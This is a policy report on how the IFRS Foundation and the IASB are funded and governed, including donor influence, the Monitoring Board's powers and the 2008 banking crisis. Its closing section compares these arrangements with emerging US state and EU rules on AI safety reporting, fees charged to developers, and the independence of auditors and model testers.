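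Funding from the United Kingdom comes from several sources. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, organises a levy that provided at least £500,000, and the Department for Business and Trade gave at least £1 million. The London Stock Exchange's owner and two charitable foundations also gave.

These schemes can also pay late. South Korea's 2024 contribution did not arrive until March 2025, so the Foundation counted two years of Korean contributions, £2 million in total, as 2025 income.

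### What the European Union pays for

The EU gives the Foundation an annual grant from its Single Market Programme, which runs from 2021 to 2027. The European Commission's *The activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024* (2026) puts the 2024 grant at €3.05 million, or 17% of contributions for the IASB's work, which made the Commission the IASB's largest contributor. None of the grant went to the ISSB, because the EU writes its own sustainability standards and has no legal mandate to adopt the ISSB's.

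The Commission's grant can cover at most 20% of the costs that qualify for it, so the Commission cannot become the IASB's main funder. The limit matters because the Commission also decides whether each new IASB standard becomes law in the EU, which gives it influence over the board even without threatening to cut the grant.

Erkki Liikanen, who chaired the Foundation's Trustees, told a committee of the European Parliament on 18 March 2026 that EU funding "has not kept pace with inflation" (Liikanen (2026)). If a grant stays the same for five years while prices rise by 3% a year, it ends up buying about 14% less without anyone deciding to cut it. FASB avoids this problem because the FAF sets a new fee every year to fit its budget.

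### How much comes from audit firms

Seven international audit networks gave the Foundation £3.4 million directly in 2025, or 5.2% of its income. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each gave $865,652. The largest firms also each gave FASB the same amount as one another in 2001.

The audit networks give more than their direct payments, because their national firms also pay through local schemes. In Canada, Germany and South Korea, these firms gave at least another £1.3 million, some of it for 2024. This brings the audit firms' share to at least 7.2% of income and 12% of contributions. Accountants' professional bodies in Canada, China and the United States gave at least £850,000 more.

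Audit firms provide a larger share of funding for the IASB than for the Foundation as a whole. According to the European Commission, the international audit networks provided 14.7% of contributions to the IASB's work in 2024. The IASB depends on them much less than it did in 2002, when Volcker told the Senate Banking Committee that the major firms paid about a third of the total.

The four largest firms also pay annual fees for licences to use the standards. The Foundation does not publish what each licensee pays, so outsiders cannot work out how much income it could lose in a dispute with the four firms. Their direct contributions alone came to about £2.7 million, twice the Foundation's surplus for the year.

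Audit firms also have influence beyond their contributions, because they apply the standards every day and know where they fail. Five of the 14 members of the committee that answers questions about applying the IASB's standards come from audit networks that contribute to the Foundation. If the committee adopts a firm's view, outsiders can seldom tell whether the firm's expertise or its money helped, though expertise is the more likely explanation. The Foundation's auditor also belongs to a contributing network, Grant Thornton, which gave $315,000.

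### The 2024 deficit and the cuts that followed

The Foundation's staff grew from 160 in 2021 to 369 at the end of 2024, mainly because it set up the ISSB and absorbed several other bodies that wrote sustainability standards. In 2024 its operating costs were £68.9 million and its income was £67.6 million. After interest, currency losses and tax, it lost £1.6 million for the year.

The Foundation began a two-year programme of savings and fundraising late in 2024. It cut 76 posts and added some new ones, which left 321 staff at the end of 2025. It gave no pay rises that year, and the Trustees waived their fees. The Trustees decided to shrink each board from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028. An ordinary board member costs £517,000 a year on average, including benefits and employer taxes, so eight fewer members would save about £4 million a year.

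These cuts brought operating costs down to £64.8 million in 2025. Income also fell, to £66.1 million, partly because companies gave less and Germany did not repeat an extra grant to the ISSB. The Foundation ended the year with a surplus of £1.3 million and reserves of £49.2 million.

The £1.3 million surplus is weaker than it looks. If half of South Korea's £2 million was for 2024, about £1 million of the surplus was a late payment. The Foundation also postponed recruitment and technology projects until 2026, when it will have to pay for them. Bloomberg Tax's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reported that the Foundation acknowledged that it needs a new funding model.

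The IFRS Foundation's reserves would cover about nine months of spending at the 2025 rate. The Foundation calculated that its income would have to fall by about 57% for it to run out of available money by June 2027, even if it made no further cuts. The more likely danger is a slow decline, in which the IASB takes on fewer projects each year because contributions don't keep up with its costs.

### Does the ISSB take money from the IASB?

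In a September 2025 speech quoted by Cooley, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the SEC might need to review its 2007 decision on foreign companies' use of international standards if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding".

Before that decision, foreign companies that used international standards had to publish a reconciliation showing how their profit and net assets would differ under American rules. If the SEC brought the requirement back, companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto would have to work out many of their figures twice. In December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, put the combined value of foreign companies listed in the United States at more than $14 trillion, about 75% of it in companies that use international standards (CLS Blue Sky Blog). The companies, rather than the Foundation, would pay for the extra work, so they would have a strong reason to press the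 Foundation to satisfy the SEC.

Hohl repeated Atkins's view of the ISSB and said his office was closely monitoring the IASB's governance and funding. According to the consulting firm A&M, he worried that the funding imbalance between the two boards might put the objectivity and quality of the IASB's standards at risk. The SEC is also redefining which foreign companies qualify for lighter reporting rules, according to Thomson Reuters, so it could limit the use of international standards in more than one way.

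The Foundation replied that investors and markets had asked for the ISSB, that the two boards "operate and are funded independently", and that neither board's standards impose requirements on the other. A spokesperson added that the Foundation was working on a long-term funding strategy, according to ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board*.

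The accounts partly support each side. In 2025 the ISSB's income was a third larger than the IASB's, and it had a surplus of £2.5 million while the IASB ran a deficit of £1.4 million. A committee of the Trustees also discussed how to respond to "declining contributions to the IASB". But the IASB's contributions rose that year from £15.2 million to £16.1 million, perhaps with help from the late Korean money, while the ISSB's fell from £25.8 million to £23.4 million. The size of the IASB's deficit also depends on how the Foundation divides shared costs, such as technology and legal staff, between the boards.

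Much of the ISSB's money would probably never have gone to accounting standards. A climate charity has little reason to pay for rules on leases, and Montreal's supporters paid to have an office in their city. But companies and audit firms use both sets of standards and may have one budget for donations, so some of the £2.5 million they gave the ISSB in 2025 might otherwise have gone to the IASB. Outsiders cannot know how much, but if it was a little over half, the ISSB's existence would account for the IASB's entire deficit.

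No US government agency contributed to the IFRS Foundation in 2025, although the SEC sits on the Monitoring Board that oversees it. American money came from charitable foundations, companies and the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

### The five-year plan

In August 2026 the Trustees approved a five-year plan to fund both boards. The IFRS Foundation (2026) announced that philanthropic, jurisdictional and other contributors had committed money to the ISSB for 2027 to 2031. The Foundation expects this money, together with existing agreements and sales, to pay for the ISSB's priorities until it can rely on funding from the countries that use its standards. The ISSB will also open an office in Geneva in 2027, with support from the Swiss authorities and private donors.

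The IASB's plan is less certain. The Trustees intend to seek contributions from every jurisdiction that uses the accounting standards and from "capital market participants that benefit from the Standards", and to earn more from licensing. In the meantime, the IASB may spend its accumulated reserves.

The ISSB therefore has committed money for five years, while the IASB has targets and reserves. Reserves are a sensible way to cover a gap, but they are hardly the "full, stable funding" that Atkins demanded. Deficits the size of the IASB's £1.4 million in 2025 would use them up very slowly, but the board would need to draw more each year if its contributions stagnated while its costs rose.

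Asking every user country to pay would be the fairest solution, but countries can refuse, so the Foundation has to persuade each one. The IFRS Foundation (2026) had already made wider participation and inflation adjustments the IASB's funding priorities in March, and the Trustees have been working on a "fair share" formula. An equal split of the IASB's costs among 140 jurisdictions would come to about £210,000 each, 25 times what Kazakhstan's central bank gave in 2025 and less than a tenth of the EU's grant. Any workable formula would have to reflect the size of each economy or stock market, as FASB's fee reflects the size of each company.

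More licensing would bring in money that donors do not control, but higher fees could discourage small countries and companies, which may use the standards partly because they are cheap to obtain. Higher fees could also make the Foundation depend more on the largest audit firms, which already pay for licences.

### Does asking the beneficiaries bring back the donor problem?

The plan is based on the principle that those who benefit from the standards should help pay for them. This is fair, but they include the companies and auditors who must follow the standards. When the Foundation asked Enron for $100,000 a year, the company's chief accounting officer wondered what access the money would buy. Bloomberg Law noted that the Foundation's reliance on voluntary money, including from large accounting firms, has raised fears that funders could influence its standards.

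The Foundation has better protection against such donors than it had in 2001. It publishes a list of contributors, although it gives many of the amounts only as a range. No private company or audit firm outside its licensing business gives much more than 1% of its income. The Trustees have also replaced its Corporate Champions Network with a Corporate Donors programme that has "an entirely philanthropic focus", which suggests that companies should expect nothing in return.

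Some ties between the Foundation and its contributors remain. At least three Trustees in 2025 were senior executives of companies that contributed: Koushik Chatterjee of Tata Steel (the only Indian contributor), Sukjoon Lee of the South Korean banking group NongHyup, and Maria Theofilaktidis of Canada's Bank of Nova Scotia. Lee and Theofilaktidis also sat on committees that dealt with funding. The three could not change standards directly, but they helped choose the people who write them.

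Pension funds and other investors would be the best donors to the Foundation because they want accounts that reveal more, but they are the hardest to persuade. They gave FASB almost nothing before 2002. Several Canadian pension funds already contribute to the Foundation, but mostly to bring the ISSB to Montreal. Stock exchanges are a reasonable second choice, although they need to keep their listed companies happy. If companies and audit firms give most of the new money, the IASB will depend more on the groups with the strongest reasons to want weaker rules.

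Turning down auditors' money would not be easy, as the experience of the Public Interest Oversight Board shows. This small body oversees the writing of international auditing standards and has been trying to rely less on auditors for funding. As public authorities had recommended, the International Federation of Accountants cut its share of the board's funding from 64% in 2022 to 26% in 2024. Too few other sponsors came forward, so the six largest audit networks filled the gap with a one-off payment of €500,000. Together, the federation and the networks still provided about 46% of the money. The federation planned to stop contributing after 2025, and the European Commission warned that the board would face another shortfall unless it found new sponsors.

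## What do the IFRS Foundation's Trustees and Monitoring Board control?

The IFRS Foundation's Trustees appoint the people who write the international standards, set their budget and decide the procedure they follow. The Monitoring Board, a group of public authorities, approves the Trustees and advises them. Neither body can decide what a standard contains or require any company to use it.

### The Trustees' powers

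Twenty-two Trustees run the IFRS Foundation under its current Constitution, which it adopted when it created the ISSB (IFRS Foundation, 2021). Six come from Asia and Oceania, six from Europe, six from the Americas and one from Africa, and the other three can come from anywhere. A region that took all three open seats would have at most nine of the 22 votes. Trustees normally serve for three years and can serve one further term.

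The Trustees must include a balance of regulators, investors, auditors, academics and people from companies that prepare accounts. Two Trustees once had to come from audit firms, but the Trustees dropped that rule when they cut the IASB from 16 members to 14, according to Accounting Today. The Constitution has no equivalent of the US rule that most trustees must have had no recent tie to an audit firm, so the balance depends on whoever makes the appointments.

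The Trustees appoint the members of both boards and can dismiss them for poor performance, misbehaviour, incapacity or breach of contract. They approve the annual budget, decide how to raise the money and write the consultation rules that the boards must follow. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. Removing a fellow Trustee or amending the Constitution takes 75% of all the Trustees, or at least 17 votes.

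The Constitution bars the Trustees from "technical matters relating to IFRS Standards". They can discuss the boards' agendas but cannot set them. The IASB consults the Trustees and the public about what to work on, then decides. It needs the votes of nine of its 14 members to issue a standard, or eight if it has a vacancy.

The Trustees can still affect the standards indirectly, because they decide whether an IASB member gets a second term and set the criteria for judging performance. A hostile majority of Trustees could treat a member's support for unpopular standards as poor performance, although the ban on Trustees' involvement in technical matters would give that member strong grounds for complaint.

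### Who sits on the Monitoring Board

The *Charter of the IFRSF Monitoring Board* (2023) lists nine members. Seven are authorities responsible for financial reporting in Brazil, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (the SEC). The other two are the board and the emerging markets committee of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators. The Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, attends as an observer without a vote.

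To qualify for a seat on the Monitoring Board, a country must have a major capital market, and its authority must control what companies report there. It must either have made the IASB's standards prominent in its market, by requiring or allowing companies to use them, or have decided to do so soon. It must also keep the standards largely unchanged, enforce them, contribute money regularly and be considering the ISSB's standards.

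The members review one another against these criteria every five years. They can suspend the vote of a member that falls short, and expel it if it still falls short at the next review. The reviews began in 2013, so the next regular one is due in 2028, though the charter allows earlier ones.

The United States does not clearly meet the criteria, because only foreign companies may use the IASB's standards there and no US government agency contributed in 2025. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has also warned against using the Foundation's standards as "a backdoor to achieve political or social agendas", as ESG Today reported. On a strict reading, the other members might have grounds to suspend the SEC's vote, but they are unlikely to try because the SEC could respond by making it harder for foreign companies to use the IASB's standards in the United States.

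The Monitoring Board decides by consensus, so any member can probably block a decision. It has no budget and is not a legal entity. Each member pays its own costs, and the member holding the chair, currently Japan's Financial Services Agency, provides the secretariat.

### What the Monitoring Board can approve

The Monitoring Board and the Trustees set out their relationship in a memorandum of understanding, which they updated in May 2023. In the text that members considered that month, the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board's *Memorandum of Understanding to Strengthen the Institutional Framework* (2023), its firmest power is to approve or reject each Trustee. Its other powers are weaker:

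- **The chairs of the IASB and the ISSB.** The Monitoring Board agrees the selection criteria with the Trustees, assesses the shortlist and can comment on the final candidate. The Trustees make the choice.
- **Money.** It reviews the budgets and whether the funding arrangements are adequate, but does not approve them.
- **The boards' work.** It can refer an issue to the IASB or the ISSB. If the board declines to take it up, the Trustees must ask the board to make reasonable efforts and to explain its refusal.

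Under the memorandum, the Monitoring Board will also neither influence the boards' decision-making on standards nor challenge the results. The SEC can write its own rule if FASB declines a referral, whereas the Monitoring Board can only ask again if its referral is declined. Its members can each act in their own jurisdictions, under their own laws.

Either side can end the memorandum with 60 days' notice. The Monitoring Board would keep its power over Trustee appointments, because that power is also in the Constitution.

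### How the Monitoring Board approved a new chair in 2026

The Trustees advertise an ordinary Trustee vacancy for at least four weeks, meet the shortlisted candidates and have an outside firm check their backgrounds. They then send one name per seat to the Monitoring Board, which interviews the candidate before deciding, according to the IFRS Foundation's website. The Monitoring Board can suggest names earlier in the process, but it can only approve or reject the final candidate.

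On 11 August 2026 the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board (2026) announced that it had approved the Trustees' choice of Steven Maijoor as their next chair. Maijoor heads supervision at the Dutch central bank and once chaired the EU's securities regulator. He has been a Trustee since January 2023 and has led the committee that checks whether the two boards follow their procedures.

Maijoor takes over from Erkki Liikanen in January 2027 for an initial three years, according to the IFRS Foundation (2026). A chair who was already a Trustee can serve no more than nine consecutive years in total, so he would have to leave by the end of 2031.

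The Trustees also named Sam Woods, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to chair the IASB for five years from October 2026. Toshiyuki Miyoshi, who chairs the Monitoring Board, said that the Board had approved Maijoor's appointment but only welcomed Woods's. An authority that wanted a more lenient IASB chair would therefore have to persuade the Trustees, since it could not veto their choice.

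Both men have supervised banks. Supervisors know that misleading accounts can hide a failing bank, but they also worry that alarming accounts could frighten depositors, so their interests can differ from investors'. That conflict was central to the IASB's most serious political crisis, in October 2008.

### The 2008 banking crisis

The dispute concerned bonds and other assets that banks held for trading. Under the IASB's rules, a bank valued these assets at current market prices and reported any fall as a loss. It could not later move them into a category where it could ignore most price changes. US rules allowed this in rare circumstances.

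After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, prices fell steeply and some markets almost stopped working. European governments complained that their banks had to report losses that American competitors could avoid. On 7 October EU finance ministers called for a quick solution that banks could use in their third-quarter results.

The European Commission could credibly threaten the IASB because it decides which IASB standards become EU law, and it was ready to change the rule for European companies itself. The IASB gave way on 13 October and issued the amendment with the Trustees' support, skipping its usual step of publishing a draft for public comment. The Commission put the amendment into EU law two days later.

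Suppose a bank held bonds worth €90 million on 1 July and €70 million on 30 September. Under the old rule, it would have reported a €20 million loss for the quarter. The amendment let banks that acted before November backdate the change to 1 July. The bank could keep the bonds in its accounts at about €90 million and report no loss, unless there was evidence that the borrowers would not pay. Deutsche Bank used the option to avoid more than €800 million of write-downs that quarter, which turned a loss before tax into a small profit.

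The IASB had some good reasons to give way. The amendment brought its rule closer to the American one, and banks had to disclose in the notes the losses they would otherwise have reported, so careful investors could still find them. If the IASB had refused, the EU might have written its own version and split the international standards.

But nobody outside the process had a proper chance to object, and backdating let banks decide with hindsight. Like FASB in 1995, the IASB gave up one rule to protect its position. The Commission could change the legal force of the standard, so it did not have to threaten the IASB's funding.

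### Why the Monitoring Board began in 2009

The Trustees created the Monitoring Board in January 2009, but the idea came before the October 2008 crisis. The EU had required listed companies to use the IASB's standards since 2005, and the SEC had just begun letting foreign companies use them without reconciling their accounts to US GAAP. Public authorities were therefore relying on a private foundation whose Trustees filled their own vacancies.

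In February 2008 the Trustees began reviewing the Constitution, starting with public accountability. They proposed a "Monitoring Group" to improve accountability without impairing the independence of standard setting, according to Accountancy Age's *IASCF constitution review proposals published*. The Constitution describes the resulting arrangement as an attempt to recreate internationally the link between national standard setters and the authorities that oversee them.

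The Monitoring Board's founding members were the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency, the SEC and two IOSCO committees. A governance review that began in 2010 examined whether the Board should have a larger part in choosing the IASB's chair and whether its role in setting the agenda was appropriate, The Accountant reported. The Monitoring Board's members now have a formal say on candidates for chair but no veto. The review also led the Monitoring Board to admit Brazil and South Korea in 2014, China in 2016 and the United Kingdom in 2023.

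The Monitoring Board could not prevent another episode like 2008, because the European Commission's power over EU law lies outside the Foundation, even though the Commission has a seat on the Board. The Constitution's consultation rules offer better protection, since they now require the IASB to publish a draft for every project. In exceptional circumstances, the IASB can shorten the comment period below the normal minimum if 75% of the Trustees agree, but it cannot skip consultation.

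A determined government could still get a rushed change after a very short consultation. But investors would see the proposal before it took effect, and at least 17 Trustees would have to support shortening the consultation.

### Three objections to the arrangement

The Foundation is a private body whose decisions affect companies and investors in more than 140 jurisdictions. Each jurisdiction chooses whether to adopt the standards, and public authorities approve every Trustee, but voters cannot remove Trustees. Small countries have little practical choice about adoption if their companies want foreign investors to understand their accounts. More than 100 of the jurisdictions that use the standards have no seat of their own on the Monitoring Board and rely on IOSCO to represent them.

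Some members of the Monitoring Board also have competing interests. The SEC oversees FASB, the IASB's main rival. China's finance ministry writes the accounting standards that Chinese companies use at home. The European Commission funds the IASB and decides whether its standards apply in the EU.

Authorities with the necessary expertise and no such interests would be hard to find. Because the members must reach consensus, no one member can take control, although any member can also block a decision. Rivals can cooperate too, as when the Trustees' executive committee met its counterparts from the FAF in June 2026 (IFRS Foundation (2026)).

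The most serious weakness is that the Monitoring Board had no money to offer when the Foundation made cuts in 2025. In a March 2025 statement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board Reaffirmed The Importance Of Oversight* (2025), it stressed the need for a sound financial foundation, enough high-quality staff and geographical balance on the two boards, but that year's cuts to staff and board seats went ahead.

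Letting the Monitoring Board approve the budget could weaken the IASB's independence. The SEC has used its power to approve the PCAOB's budget to influence the PCAOB's policy, and the Monitoring Board's nine authorities could do the same to the IASB. They could also fail to agree, and a late budget would put further pressure on the IASB.

However, the Monitoring Board's members could do more about funding without any new power over the budget. The 2023 memorandum includes the aim of a "non-voluntary, transparent and stable funding platform". Most of the authorities that signed it could press their governments for a compulsory levy on listed companies, like the one Congress created for FASB. Atkins instead made his threat over the IASB's funding in a speech at an OECD event in Paris, where he could apply more pressure than the Monitoring Board's rules allow. He may also have raised the matter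 privately with the other members.

### The 2026 proposals for smaller boards

On 18 August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) published proposals to amend its Constitution so that the IASB and the ISSB would each normally have eight to 12 members instead of 14. The Trustees expect each board to have 10 members from 2028. They will decide on the final wording after considering comments, which are due by 16 November 2026.

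The Trustees had already decided to shrink the boards, so they asked for views on how to do so. They argue that smaller boards can still include a wide enough range of backgrounds. The Monitoring Board can advise on the amendments, but the Constitution does not require its approval.

Each board would have two members from Asia and Oceania, two from Europe, two from the Americas and one from Africa. A 10-member board would have three open seats, including the chair's, while the IASB currently has one. The Trustees would have more freedom to choose good candidates from anywhere, but fewer countries would have a member on the board.

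Because the boards would be smaller, the proposal also changes the voting rule. A standard would need a simple majority plus one, and an abstention would still count as a vote against.

| Size of board and voting rule | Votes needed for a standard | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 members, current rule | 9 | 6 |
| 10 members, current rule | 8 | 3 |
| 10 members, proposed rule | 7 | 4 |

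Without a new voting rule, three members of a smaller board could block any standard. Under the proposal, blocking a standard would take four members, compared with six now, and passing one would take 70% of the board instead of 64%. Smaller boards would therefore make it slightly harder to replace an old rule with a new one.

Another amendment could affect independence more, although the Trustees present it as a clarification. IASB members now start with a five-year term. The new wording would allow a first term of "up to five years" and one or more renewals, usually up to eight years in total. The Trustees say this would let them fit terms to the needs of the boards and their members. It would also let them appoint a member for two years at a time, and a member who needs frequent renewals has more reason to please them. A minimum first term of five years would remove most of that risk.

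The proposals would also make both boards more accountable by requiring them to publish their reasons with every draft and standard. The Constitution currently says only that they should normally do so, though this is already their practice.

### How FASB and the IASB compare

FASB has one powerful overseer, the SEC, which could end its standing. The IASB has many weak overseers, and no single authority could end its standing, though losing the EU would damage it severely. The table compares the two boards on the four points where they can be influenced.

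| Point of influence | FASB | IASB | Example of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | A compulsory fee covers about 53% of the 2026 budget, and publishing and other income cover the rest | Voluntary contributions provided about 57% of income in 2025, and licensing and sales provided the rest | In 2001 Enron wanted to know what access a donation to the IASB's foundation would buy |
| Appointments | The FAF's trustees appoint board members and their own successors, after hearing the SEC's views | The Trustees appoint board members, and the Monitoring Board approves the Trustees | In 1996 the SEC forced the FAF to give most trustees' seats to representatives of the public and investors |
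| Budget | The FAF's trustees approve it, and the SEC reviews the fee | The Trustees approve it, and the Monitoring Board reviews it | In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop the SEC from reviewing FASB's budget |
| Legal force | The SEC recognises the standards for US public companies | Each jurisdiction decides for itself | In 2008 the European Commission was ready to change an IASB rule for EU companies |

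## Who writes and checks AI safety reporting rules today, and who pays them?

No organisation sets standards for AI safety reports as FASB and the IASB do for company accounts. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states now require frontier developers to report on safety, but mostly let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. Taxpayers, donors and the developers pay for most of the outside checking. New York is about to add a compulsory charge on developers.

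### What developers must report

California was the first US state to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, although she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the final version, which closely follows California's law, in March 2026. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports,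 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

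Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). It also takes effect at the start of 2027.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Developers can do this by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model. Meta refused to sign, but developers outside the code must still show that they comply with the Act.

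The United States has no equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require transparency and outside audits and override some state laws, but MLex reported in September that it had not advanced. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

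### Each developer writes its own standard

The American state laws lack much of what an accounting standard would provide. A New York developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework, but the Act does not list the tests it must run. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

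Suppose two developers each test a model on 100 tasks related to biological weapons, and each model gives useful help on 30. One developer's framework sets the threshold for dangerous capability at 25 tasks, and the other's sets it at 50. The first developer must explain what it did about a dangerous capability, while the second can report that its model passed. Both have complied with the law, but a reader who sees only the summaries may think the second model is safer.

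This also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that adopts a strict framework risks a penalty if it falls short, while violations of a vague framework are harder to detect. Accounting would have the same problem if companies chose their own rules and regulators only checked that they followed them.

One argument for leaving developers this freedom is that methods for testing AI models change quickly, so a detailed rule could lock in a poor test. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a respected standard setter existed, its work could enter the reports this way without a new law, although a developer could still explain that it had adopted very little of it.

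### New York's charge on developers

The RAISE Act is the clearest example so far of a law making frontier developers pay for their own oversight. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The state's Department of Financial Services charges these companies "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act.

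The money pays for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the department. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identifies Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the Act, as DIGIT's first full-time employee. DIGIT has opened its registration portal, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

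The RAISE Act's charge on developers resembles FASB's accounting support fee in that developers who dislike a rule cannot reduce what they pay, and the state can recover only its costs. But section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets out how to divide FASB's fee among companies, whereas the RAISE Act does not specify what each developer's share is proportional to. The department could base shares on revenue, computing power or something else, so developers have a reason to lobby over the formula as well as the rules.

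The sanction for not paying is also less certain than FASB's, which puts a company's audit at risk. After a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty equal to the unpaid charge. This penalty might be added to the charge, doubling the bill, or it might only let the state collect what it is owed. The separate penalty of $1,000 a day applies to companies that fail to file a disclosure statement or to correct a false one. The Act makes payment a condition of operating in New York but does not specify how the state would stop a company that refused to pay. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

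DIGIT is also quite different from FASB because it enforces rules as well as writing them. It can add reporting requirements, receives the reports and can impose penalties, and the same charge pays for all of this work. It reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor nominates. Developers have little control over its funding, but a new governor could change its direction.

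### California's verifiers and auditors

California signed two laws on outside checks on 9 September 2026. Neither charges developers a fee or creates a body to write safety standards.

The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay its verifier "at reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company must not control the verifier's conclusions. Verifiers must also report each year any changes in their funding that affect their independence.

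Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and the ban on payment by results removes the crudest form of pressure. But a verifier that gives a harsh assessment can still lose the next contract. This can happen more easily under SB 813 than in accounting, because developers don't have to hire a verifier at all, while a listed company that drops its auditor has to hire another.

Each applicant to become a verifier also proposes the benchmarks and methods it would use, and the agency considers existing standards when it decides whom to designate. A developer could therefore choose the verifier whose methods suit it best, as if a company could choose its accounting rules along with its auditor. The agency could prevent this by requiring verifiers to use similar methods. SB 813 requires it to convene working groups to help identify standards. Those groups must include engineers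 from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts.

Developers will have some reason to hire a verifier voluntarily. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. This may encourage serious audits, but developers will be paying for evidence they hope to use in their own defence.

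The second law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether AI companies have the controls that state law requires. From January 2029, only registered auditors may do this work. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the main independence rules bar auditors from checking their own work and from assigning anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could treat a company leniently and join it soon afterwards.

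Auditors pay for the registry through an annual fee capped at the reasonable cost of running it. In August 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 40 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a small AI testing firm, so the state may have to subsidise the registry to avoid driving small auditors away.

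The fees go into a state fund that the agency can spend only "upon appropriation by the Legislature". Lawmakers could therefore hold up money that auditors had already paid, whereas FASB's fee needs no annual appropriation.

AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants differently. They satisfy its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of conduct of their professional body, the AICPA. Using established professional rules is sensible for a new field, but it means the AICPA will write rules for work its members sell, as it did before FASB existed.

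OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws and the Illinois audit law. Illinois made audits compulsory, so the companies' support doesn't show that the laws are weak. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in a blog post, quoted by MLex, that the company would prefer federal requirements but that California could help set the rules until those exist. BSA, a software industry group, objected that California was moving before AI standards were ready. It has a point, as AB 1405 tells auditors to use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

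### Who pays the bodies that exist

The table covers the main bodies that write AI safety rules or check developers' work.

| Body | What it does | Who pays | Who chooses its leaders | Money from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Oversees the code of practice and enforces the rules for general-purpose models | EU budget | European Commission | No fee |
| New York's DIGIT | Writes and enforces reporting rules | Large frontier developers | State government | Compulsory charge |
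| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models and publishes voluntary guidance | US taxpayers | Commerce Department | No fee for testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and researches safeguards | UK taxpayers | Science and technology department | No fee for testing |
| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research | Tests models and reviews frameworks with DIGIT | State money and donations | Interim directors from Cornell Tech and Columbia University | No compulsory charge |
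| Frontier Model Forum | Publishes shared safety practices | Member companies | Member companies | Relies on members' fees |
| METR | Tests models and reviews developers' safety claims | Donations | Its own board | Takes no payment for evaluations, but has accepted free model access and computing credits |
| AVERI | Researches and promotes independent audits | Donations | Its own board | Has accepted gifts from non-executive staff of AI companies |

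The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is the closest to writing a common standard for safety practices, but it is the least independent of the companies the standard would cover. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, stays independent of those companies but has no authority over them.

Access to models, as well as money, can compromise testers' independence. Government institutes and METR often need developers to let them examine a model before its release, and developers can usually refuse. A tester that publishes an embarrassing result could lose early access to the next model, even if it took no money from the company. Auditors of company accounts face less of this risk, because a company that hides its books from its auditor cannot get a clean opinion.

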